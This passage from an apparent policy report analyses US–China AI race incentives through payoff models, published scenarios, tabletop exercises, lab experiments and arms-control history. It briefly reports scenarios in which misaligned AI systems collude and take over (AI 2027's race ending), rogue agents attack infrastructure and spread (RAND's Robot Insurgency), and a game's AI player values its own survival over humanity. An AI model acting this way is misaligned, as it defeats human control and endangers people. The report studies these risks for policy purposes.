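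*Total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence) describes Plan A as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other will cut corners. Such a deal would be enough in an assurance game. But the plan also includes threats, which suggests that it isn't meant to rely on both governments preferring mutual restraint. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's data centres, and some data centres would be located in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war, as Rodriguez and Cox explain.

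The threats lower the payoff for racing alone. With *G* at 10 and *c* at 4, a country gains 6 by racing against a restrained rival. Suppose that a country caught cheating loses its data centres and ends up 10 worse off than under mutual restraint. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 37.5 per cent, so inspections could miss half of all cheating and still deter it.

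Putting data centres in third countries also addresses part of Mazarr's objection that sabotage on the necessary scale would require nuclear weapons. But the arrangement brings back another problem, because each side must be sure it could still respond if the other pressed its switch first.

Hidden chips make that problem worse. Rodriguez and Cox report that the two countries could declare about 99 per cent of computing power, and Astral Codex Ten puts the share of chips that inspectors could trace at about 98.5 per cent. The remaining chips matter little while the declared data centres are running. But if the two countries destroyed each other's declared data centres, only the hidden chips would be left, and the country that had hidden more would be ahead.

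### Why would the leader agree?

In AI 2027, the United States turns down almost the same offer. Plan A differs mainly in what the American government wants. Astral Codex Ten describes the Plan A scenario as one where America chooses well and the other countries behave naturally. This tests whether restraint would be China's best reply to American restraint. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if restraint is also America's best reply to China, which Plan A assumes.

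Friedman's main complaint in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply stipulate the political change on which the policy depends. He also reports that Plan A's authors individually give it between a 3 and a 15 per cent chance of happening. They put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent, or about 6 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly.

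A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that, by 2028, American leaders would have to believe both that superintelligence is coming and that everything they do about it depends on China. Most politicians, the commenter says, treat AI and China as separate subjects. The commenter adds that a government that believed both would probably take over the AI companies, an outcome the plan does not consider. If so, the belief that makes a deal possible might first produce a state-run race.

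### Stopping first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has proposed a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development until it could proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe applications. The agreement would cap the computation used in a training run, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used.

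It would also restrict dangerous research, which is much harder to detect. This restriction is necessary because better methods achieve more with the same computation. If efficiency doubled every year, then after ten years a run at the legal limit would achieve about as much as a thousand such runs today.

MIRI thinks premature superintelligence may well kill everyone, whoever builds it. Two governments that fully agreed with this would have little reason to cheat, since winning would be worthless. MIRI's proposal nevertheless centres on verification, because the parties don't trust each other. This makes sense if a government that fears extinction can't tell whether its rival does too, or suspects the rival of believing it could safely go a little further than the treaty allows. These doubts turn what would otherwise be close to harmony into an assurance game.

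Plan A rejects a complete and permanent halt, which it calls Plan S. According to hardlyworking1, Plan A predicts that such a pause would collapse within years or decades, and that the risk from secret projects would grow the longer it lasted. MIRI's halt would end once development was safe, but nobody knows when that would be, so the objection still partly applies.

Suppose a secret project moves at a tenth of the old pace. After ten years in which all other projects halt completely, it would be ahead of everyone by what used to be a year's progress. If the declared projects had moved at a fifth of the old pace instead, the secret project would be behind them by the same amount. Both plans assume that inspectors will miss some chips, but a cheat gains more from those chips under a complete halt. Aschenbrenner drew the same distinction between arms control with thousands of warheads and arms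 control with none.

The example assumes that the secret project can't copy the declared ones. If it can, it starts from their results and adds its own, so it stays ahead under either plan. Advancing slowly also brings the dangerous systems nearer, which MIRI would consider a much worse risk than a small secret project. A government's choice between the plans would depend mostly on how much it trusted scientists to notice the danger in time.

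### Surviving second place

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy starts from the loser's payoff. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the transition to AGI turns out, and to keep its long-term options open. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. They took the idea from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

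They don't aim to slow anyone down, but their strategy might do so if it worked. In the RAND model, a country that can tolerate coming second has a higher *B* and therefore a smaller prize gap. With *x* at 0.3, cutting the gap from 50 to 15 reduces *G* from 10 to 3. If *c* is 4, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, though each side would still need to be more than 75 per cent confident in the other's restraint. American defences could also reduce China's racing gain, since China would win less by overtaking a country that nobody could dominate.

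Unlike the plans above, these measures don't require the United States to know what China wants or how far its project has got. But Aschenbrenner would reply that no defence can survive a rival with superintelligence, because even nuclear forces would be vulnerable. If so, *B* stays close to zero and Rideout changes nothing. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes are as relevant here as they were to the danger of preventive war.

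Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also put stability first. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep real control over their lives, and that building the institutions for this requires a stable enough balance among competing powers.

### Sets of futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel et al., 2025), from RAND, describes eight futures and gives most weight to how centralised AGI development is. If a few actors control development, the United States or one of its rivals may gain a large advantage. If many do, the world may have several strong powers, or non-state groups may cause instability.

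The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also sorts its scenarios by concentration, and adds speed as a criterion. It has five core scenarios with two endings each.

In the terms used here, concentration mostly changes the prize gap and the number of players, while speed changes how many rounds are left. A reader can't tell from either whether a government would prefer a safe second place to a risky first. Two governments could face the same future and still be playing different games, which may be why each of the European scenarios can end in two ways.

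### Whose China?

Americans and Europeans wrote all of these scenarios, so the payoffs they assign to China are outsiders' guesses. No Chinese scenario as detailed as AI 2027 has become well known abroad, although some may exist that haven't been translated.

Chinese readers follow the American literature. A centre at Fudan University, commenting on *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), calls technological change an "irreversible tide" and asks what last strategic card humanity should keep in reserve. The blogger yfgit2012 (2025) summarised AI 2027 in Chinese and found its endings clichéd. Neither comment shows whether the Chinese government would race if the United States held back.

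The scenario writers fill this gap differently. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, but plans for an all-out Chinese effort. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a leader who distrusts software companies, commits late to the race and then begs for a pause. In Plan A, China joins because the deal is good for it. If China behaved as it does in Plan A, the ending of *Situational Awareness* would have to change, even if every technical claim in it were correct.

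### Does a bigger lead make the leader more careful?

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shares several assumptions with Aschenbrenner's scenario. In both, AI automates its own research, a few months could be decisive, and Chinese spies steal American secrets. But Aschenbrenner expects a government with a comfortable lead to use some of it to work on safety. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American lead grows from two months to three and the president becomes less willing to stop.

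The disagreement is about how much a government values another month of lead once it is ahead. If it mainly fears defeat, extra months soon lose their value and it can be more careful. If it wants the largest possible victory, or thinks its engineers have the danger under control, it will always want a longer lead. Evidence on this could appear before superintelligence. A government that relaxed its deadlines and paid for more safety testing as its lead grew would be behaving as Aschenbrenner expects.

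Table 14. The games behind the scenarios

| Scenario | Who chooses | Turning point | Ranking of outcomes | What the players can see | What ends the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | The United States and its allies, then China | Automated AI research, around 2027 | Each side would race against a restrained rival; a win with a long lead is best for the United States | Too little to catch a cheat in time | A decisive American lead, then a deal on American terms |
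| AI 2027, race ending | A company and government committee, the president, later the AI systems | Committee vote in October 2027 | United States: racing alone is best. China: mutual restraint is best once it is behind | The rival's rough position; disputed signs of misalignment | Misaligned systems make their own deal and take over |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The same committee and president | The same vote | United States: careful development with a lead is better than full speed | The reasoning of the new AI system, which humans can read | Safer American systems that stay ahead |
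| AI 2040: Plan A | The United States first, then China and others | A deal before superintelligence would arrive in 2030 | Both: mutual restraint is better than racing alone, once the threats count | About 99 per cent of computing power | A gradual, supervised arrival in 2040 |
| MIRI's agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | A halt before dangerous systems exist | Both: mutual restraint is best, and winning is worth little or nothing | Chips and large training runs; research much less | Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe |
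| Rideout, by Frelinger and Mueller | The United States alone | None | Second place is tolerable | The strategy does not depend on seeing the rival's project | Nothing has to |
| Pavel and colleagues' eight futures | Few or many developers, depending on the future | The arrival of AGI | Varies | Varies | One side's advantage, several strong powers or disorder |

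## How do players behave when the race is simulated?

AI 2027 and Plan A specify when a government stops racing and starts to cooperate. In a tabletop exercise, people playing officials or executives make that decision, while a facilitator describes a crisis and how it develops.

RAND runs a series of these exercises called Day After AGI. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions in about a year across nine scenarios, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. Typically, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the group discusses possible responses and recommends some to the president. A second briefing then describes what happens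 next, usually a worsening of the crisis, and the group decides again.

China appears only in the briefings, so the players can say what they would do about it but never see how it would respond.

### A Chinese moonshot

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

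Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

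In terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, the players were arguing about the prize gap and *c*. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. They also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were technically believable, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

It is harder to tell whether these beliefs caused the recommendations. A player who already distrusted China might have favoured acceleration from the start and used the first-mover advantage to justify it. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that any lead would disappear within a year and comparing their advice with the other half's.

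### When a rogue AI attacks everyone

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025 and describe it in *Infinite Potential*. It begins when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the American government can't work out who is responsible. The players' plans for China depended on whom they suspected.

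Table 15. What Robot Insurgency players wanted to do about China

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

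The players thought they had to choose one of these, since it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories. All four groups then said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

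A single fact therefore took the players from possible war to cooperation. But the organisers supplied that fact, and nobody was there to dispute it on China's behalf. In a real crisis, Beijing might not believe the explanation, especially if it came as late as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face breach.

The players had not moved from racing to restraint, either. They wanted help containing a rogue agent, which would benefit each country whatever the other did. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. In every group, at least some players argued that the United States would need AI to defend itself against such attacks, and they wanted a plan to keep AI research going. Smith and colleagues list five kinds of plan that players asked for, none of which involves both countries slowing down. A Chinese team might have proposed a mutual slowdown.

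### Turning on a national champion

The American exercises don't show how governments with smaller AI industries would behave. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report on three sessions they ran, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. The officials played a cabinet whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks.

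For the cabinet, acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a failure and turning against a strategic asset. The cabinet also relied on the developer's own account of the model's risks. In the second turn, a competitor's equally capable model appeared with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The cabinet's influence over FlowGPT's developer did not help it deal with this model.

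Players disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. They needed other countries' help, but negotiations were too slow during the crisis. They had no agreed threshold for calling an incident a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

Nobody in this scenario was close to dominating the world, yet the government had a political reason to protect its own company. A superpower that had spent years promising to win the AI race would probably find it even harder to act against its leading laboratory.

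### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The RAND players make two decisions, while Intelligence Rising follows the race over a longer period, so its players can make agreements and then break them. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a more structured game in 2019. Players act as the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build what the designers call radically transformative AI.

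*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first released October 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but challenges to the agreements' robustness also recurred, so cooperation was harder to sustain than to start.

Two other recurring themes may help explain why. One is cybersecurity. If one team can steal another's model, a team that slows down may lose its lead even if nobody openly breaks the agreement. The other is that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI. A side that makes a breakthrough, for example, may no longer want an agreement that suited it before.

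The facilitators also concluded that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. This is weaker evidence than 43 games might suggest, because people remember dramatic games better than dull ones and some of the paper's authors also designed the game. If its rules make a rushed system likely to cause a disaster, the disasters players see will reflect that assumption.

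### A player for the AI

The team behind AI 2027 runs its own tabletop game, in which one player acts as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing that role. He first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, because he and the game's creators believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The resulting AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

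When a simulation includes an AI player, two governments can keep an agreement and still lose, as in the race ending of AI 2027. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the rogue agent never communicated with the players, who could only guess its goals.

The dice also make any single game hard to interpret. A roll decides whether the AI has good values, so a reckless government may do well by luck and a careful one may do badly. The people playing China can affect the result just as much. If they are timid, an early deal may look impossible only because nobody proposed one.

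### Experiments with real money

Laboratory experiments can repeat the same game many times, pay people according to their choices and change one condition at a time. The experiments below used students and did not involve AI, but they tested some of the same incentives.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had students play prisoner's dilemmas with different chances of another round. They cooperated about 9 per cent of the time when they knew there would be only one round, and about 38 per cent when there was a three-in-four chance of another after each round. This supports the prediction that restraint weakens as the end approaches. But even when another round was likely, the students defected most of the time.

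In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) had groups of six students play a game that simulated a shared disaster. Each student received €40 and could pay up to €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, all six risked losing whatever money they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten did when it was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

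With a 10 per cent risk, missing the target made sense, because a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, while one who paid a fair share of the target would keep €20. With a 90 per cent risk, a student in a group that missed the target could expect to keep €4 at most, yet half the groups still missed it. Those students were in something like an assurance game, and knowing about the danger did not guarantee that they would trust each other to pay.

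Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the danger. Groups usually avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, the amount they had to contribute to prevent it, even if they were unsure how much damage a disaster would do. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold. If the threshold is known, one player's failure to contribute can cause the disaster, so contributing is worthwhile if the others do. When it is uncertain, each missing contribution adds only a little to the risk, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

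If the same is true of AI, agreeing on which capabilities would cause a loss of control might matter more than agreeing on how terrible it would be. Governments are far from agreeing on which capabilities those are.

None of these three experiments offered a prize for finishing first. An experiment closer to the AI race would have two players compete for one and vary its size separately from the shared loss.

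### How much can a few groups tell us?

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China. Even if only half of all such groups would want one, all four would agree about one time in 16. The groups also weren't independent, since the same organisation recruited them and wrote the scenario, which it changed slightly between runs. RAND has run a larger set of exercises on biological threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants, in which an AI-made virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic.

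Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND looked for people whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, so the players may have taken the idea of a rogue AI more seriously than a real cabinet would.

Players in these exercises faced no real consequences for their choices. They could recommend an entente with China without having to defend it in Congress, or a military response without anyone dying. We don't know which of these options the lack of consequences favors more, so we can't correct for it. The results may also depend on the facilitator, who leads the discussion, and on RAND's analysts, who decide afterwards which issues mattered most.

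According to Girven, the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", so the four groups' agreement is not a forecast that the United States and China would cooperate against a rogue AI. But some findings require only one session. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and realized they didn't know whether the government could. Officials can then check whether that gap exists in reality.

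Exercises can also show people options they have overlooked, but only if someone in the room thinks of them. The economist Thomas Schelling, who took part in war games during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent that makes its own plans is therefore useful, because a scripted one can only do what the organisers have already imagined.

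Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack, which would help show how much of the hostility towards China came from uncertainty about who was to blame. CNAS has proposed another useful exercise, in which the American government would test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That exercise would need a Chinese team free to hide its progress, retaliate or offer a deal, preferably played by people who know how Chinese officials think.

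## Is it better to negotiate early, after a shock, or close to the threshold?

Players in RAND's exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis began. Setting up a channel requires little of either government at any stage, but what each would give up by limiting AI development changes as the technology advances. The United States and China could negotiate a limit while transformative AI still looks distant, in the months after an accident, or when the threshold is clearly close. The longer they wait, the more they will know about the danger, but the leading country will have more to give up and both will have less time to build an inspection system.

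### Before anyone knows who will lead

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people agree on fairer rules when they can't predict how the rules will affect them, a condition they called the veil of uncertainty. Unlike people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who have to imagine that they don't know their own place in society, these negotiators know who they are but not where they will stand in ten years. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young 1989) brought the idea into the study of treaties, mostly on natural resources and the environment.

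Suppose the first country to reach transformative AI gets a payoff of 60 and the second gets 10, and racing lowers each country's expected payoff by 4. The two could instead agree to hold back and have the winner give the loser 15. For simplicity, this example assumes that the agreement doesn't change either country's odds of winning and that both keep their word.

Table 16. When the United States would sign (invented numbers)

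| US chance of coming first | Expected payoff from a race | Expected payoff from the agreement | Largest payment the US would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 35 | any |
| 70% | 41 | 39 | 10 |
| 90% | 51 | 43 | 5 |

At even odds, the United States is as likely to receive the payment as to make it, so the size of the payment doesn't matter and the agreement saves it the cost of the race. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, it would refuse to promise 15 but would promise up to 10. A lead therefore still allows an agreement, but on worse terms for the country behind. Evidence of danger would make the leader willing to promise more. If the race cost each side 20 instead of 4, the United States would promise up to 25 even with a 90 per cent chance of winning.

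Overconfidence can make both countries less uncertain about who will win, even when neither is really ahead. If Washington and Beijing each put their own chances at 70 per cent, both will refuse to promise 15 per cent, though they can't both be right. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, which suggests that Washington already has little of this uncertainty.

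Early agreement also requires less sacrifice, since a government that hasn't yet built a system gives up only its plans for it. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are now so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They want the leading states and companies to enforce standards that would make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Applying such standards to future systems would be much cheaper than refitting old ones, which is a reason to start before armies depend on AI.

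### Rules for a technology that nobody understands yet

The main objection to early rules comes from Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

The first detailed American plan for controlling nuclear energy, in March 1946, shows what can go wrong. It would have let countries run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts at the time believed couldn't be used in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that denaturing fuel in this way isn't technically possible. If countries had adopted the plan, it would have spread bomb material around the world with international approval.

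AI rules can go out of date quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report any training run of more than a hundred trillion trillion operations. Eleven months later OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it used more computation to answer, but the threshold counted only computation used in training. Rendall and colleagues conclude that AGI's effect on international relations is also very hard to predict, because the path of the technology and society's response are both uncertain and influence each other.

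Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. But in a treaty between rivals, a clause that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken.

His objection also applies to some clauses much more than others. Negotiators have to know which systems are dangerous before they can set a limit on training, but they don't need to know this to agree that the winner will share medicines or that each side will report accidents. The veil of uncertainty helps most with clauses about who gets what. The two arguments are therefore compatible if governments agree early on how to share the benefits and leave the technical limits until they know more.

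### Holding out for better terms

A long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to keep, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that it can also make the agreement harder to reach. States have to choose among many possible treaties. Both sides would prefer any of these to no treaty, but they disagree about which is best. If the treaty will last a long time, good terms are worth more, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

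Suppose two versions of an AI treaty are identical except that each gives a different side an extra 2 units of benefit a year. A side that holds out for its preferred version for a year loses 6 units, because the race continues in the meantime. If the treaty will last two years, the preferred version is worth only 4 units more, so neither side should hold out for it. If the treaty will last ten years, the preferred version is worth 20 units more, and holding out is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will give in is above 30 per cent. For a thirty-year treaty, that chance need only be above 10 per cent.

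This counts against signing early, because an early treaty would run for longer before the threshold. But the effect is weaker when governments are unsure which terms will favour them. A government that is only 60 per cent sure which version favours it expects to gain 0.4 a year from getting its way, or 4 over ten years, which isn't worth a year's delay. The worst time to bargain would be when both governments expect the treaty to last and each already knows which terms suit it.

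Fearon also doubts that states facing different issues are playing different two-by-two games. He thinks nearly every attempt at cooperation has a bargaining stage followed by an enforcement stage that resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that this account explains the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation did. The tables in this report so far have a single cell for mutual restraint, but in a real negotiation that cell would contain many possible treaties. Two governments could both be in an assurance game, trust each other completely and still spend years arguing over whose data centres inspectors visit first.

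### Waiting to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which delay has a benefit. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of patent races.

Each of two states has a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period it decides whether to deploy the technology, and which version to deploy. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has learned more than that version demands. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely. A disaster costs each state 1, winning costs nothing, and losing costs *e*, a number below 1 called enmity.

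In an example with numbers close to one of the paper's, two states are tied at level 2, and a cautious version of the technology has a 13 per cent chance of winning in any one period and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both states wait until one of them reaches level 3, each wins half the time and expects to lose *e*/2. With *e* at 0.1, a state's expected gain from deploying now is 0.0065 (a 13 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 0.05) and its expected loss is 0.0095 (a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.95 more), so both wait. With *e* at 0.5, the expected gain is 0.0325 and the expected loss is 0.0075, so both deploy. They switch from waiting to deploying when *e* rises above about one-seventh.

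A state that has fallen behind may take a much riskier gamble. At level 1, the best gamble open to it might have a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster. If the state is otherwise almost certain to lose and *e* is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.015 and the expected loss is 0.055, so it holds back. If *e* is 0.9, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, so the expected gain rises to 0.027 and the expected loss falls to 0.011. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar in human players, who chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices.

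Learning more about AI can sometimes increase the danger. In another of the paper's examples, where *e* is 0.3, the states always use their most powerful systems once the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle into using weaker versions or none. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Governments that wait until AI is better understood may pass through a stage when it looks just safe enough to use.

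The model also leaves out some of what makes AI worrying. In the model, states learn at the same rate whatever they do, and nothing can go wrong before they deploy. With AI, researchers may have to build a dangerous system to understand it. The results were largely the same in a version of the model without the assumption that the highest level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

The bigger problem with using the model to argue for late negotiation is that its states delay deployment, not talks. They wait without a treaty if enmity is low, but if it is high, they deploy while their diplomats are still learning. Postponing talks is therefore safest between rivals who hardly need an agreement. In the model, lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster and often reduces it, so early talks could help even without producing limits, if they made each side less afraid of losing.

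The size of the lead may matter more than the date. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A leader with a tiny lead presumably has little to offer that the laggard couldn't soon discover for itself. The need for a gap is in tension with the veil of uncertainty, which favours negotiating when the two look equal.

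### Would a faster race bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps would speed up AGI development to shorten the uncertain period before AGI, which she sees as the main danger. She also expects AGI to help, because governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Rivals could then compare forecasts through shared procedures without opening up their systems.

Her argument depends on two stated assumptions, one of which is that full AGI is still 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. If he is right, little of the murky period is left to shorten, and speeding up further would mainly leave less time for safety work.

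The other assumption is that rivals can see a fair amount of each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training runs and the energy that data centres use. The editors of Kreps and colleagues doubt that racers would allow this, and suggest that competitive pressure might make transparency less likely. Kreps says that a state that discloses its progress while its rival stays secret may lose out, as in a prisoner's dilemma. She hopes small, verifiable steps would avoid this problem.

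She cites 1945 to 1962 as a period of dangerous uncertainty, with crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. But the worst of these crises came 13 years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Even after both sides had the bomb, it was unclear what each intended to do with it. Satellites later made it easier for each to count the other's missiles, which supports her case for transparency much more than her case for speed. Even on her argument, the two countries would need to agree early on what to show each other.

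### Ten months after Hiroshima

A shock can give negotiators the attention they lack in quiet times, and Young thought that crises made it easier to create international rules. But the attention soon fades, as it did after several of the disasters described earlier, so negotiators need to have a draft agreement and a means of verification ready.

The American proposal to put atomic energy under international control followed the shock of Hiroshima, and American officials had several drafts to draw on. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished, but said almost nothing about verification. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, Bush added a sequence of steps, with the United States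 giving up its weapons last.

The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee thought inspection alone would fail. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants, and to spread the plants among countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the system broke down. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on openness and Soviet cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

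Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the proposal, changed much of this. His version, presented on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005), threatened violators with swift punishment and removed the veto that the Soviet Union could have used to block that punishment. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. If talks broke down halfway, the Americans would have both the bombs and a map of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets were being asked to show their only two cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

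Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, so the United States would disarm before it had any guarantees. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Formal talks dragged on until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed only in 1957.

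Ten months was fast for such an ambitious proposal, but by then it was already clear who was ahead. The United States had the bomb, and many of its officials expected to keep the monopoly for years. One war plan assumed it would last until 1956. Bush and Conant's warning was much closer, since the first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. If officials had believed them, they would have had more reason to offer better terms.

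Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Stalin was committed to his own bomb from August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to attack. Support in Washington was shallow, and Baruch's team gave up on international control once the Soviets had refused its preferred terms. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

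Bohr's proposed approach to Stalin would have come before anyone had a bomb to give up, but Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, and we can't know whether Stalin would have trusted the offer. The case does show that a shock alone doesn't make rivals want the same treaty. All the drafts that mattered in 1946 were American, and the Soviets saw them as attempts to keep an American lead.

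The test ban talks offer a better model of preparation. In the summer of 1958, before the negotiations started, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of monitoring posts could detect nuclear explosions. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought. The diplomats argued about inspections for the next few years, but they at least shared a technical question. For AI, the equivalent would be joint work on how to count chips or recognise a large training run, done before an accident makes it urgent.

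### How much time does a treaty need?

Past agreements give a rough idea of the pace.

Table 17. How long six arms agreements took

| Agreement | From start of talks to signature | From signature to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | 4 years 11 months |
| SALT I, limits on missiles and missile defence, 1972 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | 2 years 10 months |
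| INF Treaty, ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 6 years | 6 months | 6 years 6 months |
| START I, cuts in long-range nuclear forces, 1991 | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months | 12 years 5 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months | 17 years 1 month |
| New START, further cuts, 2010 | 11 months | 10 months | 1 year 9 months |

The table includes only talks that produced a treaty, and it omits the wait before they began. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published as the United States prepared for a second round of SALT, treats the failure of 1946 as the start of the arms race that SALT was meant to curb. SALT I was signed almost 26 years after Baruch's speech.

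The quick agreements had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. New START's negotiators inherited definitions and inspection methods from START I. SALT I relied on satellites for verification, without inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the slowest of the six, opened private factories to inspectors, which is closer to what an AI treaty would have to do with data centres.

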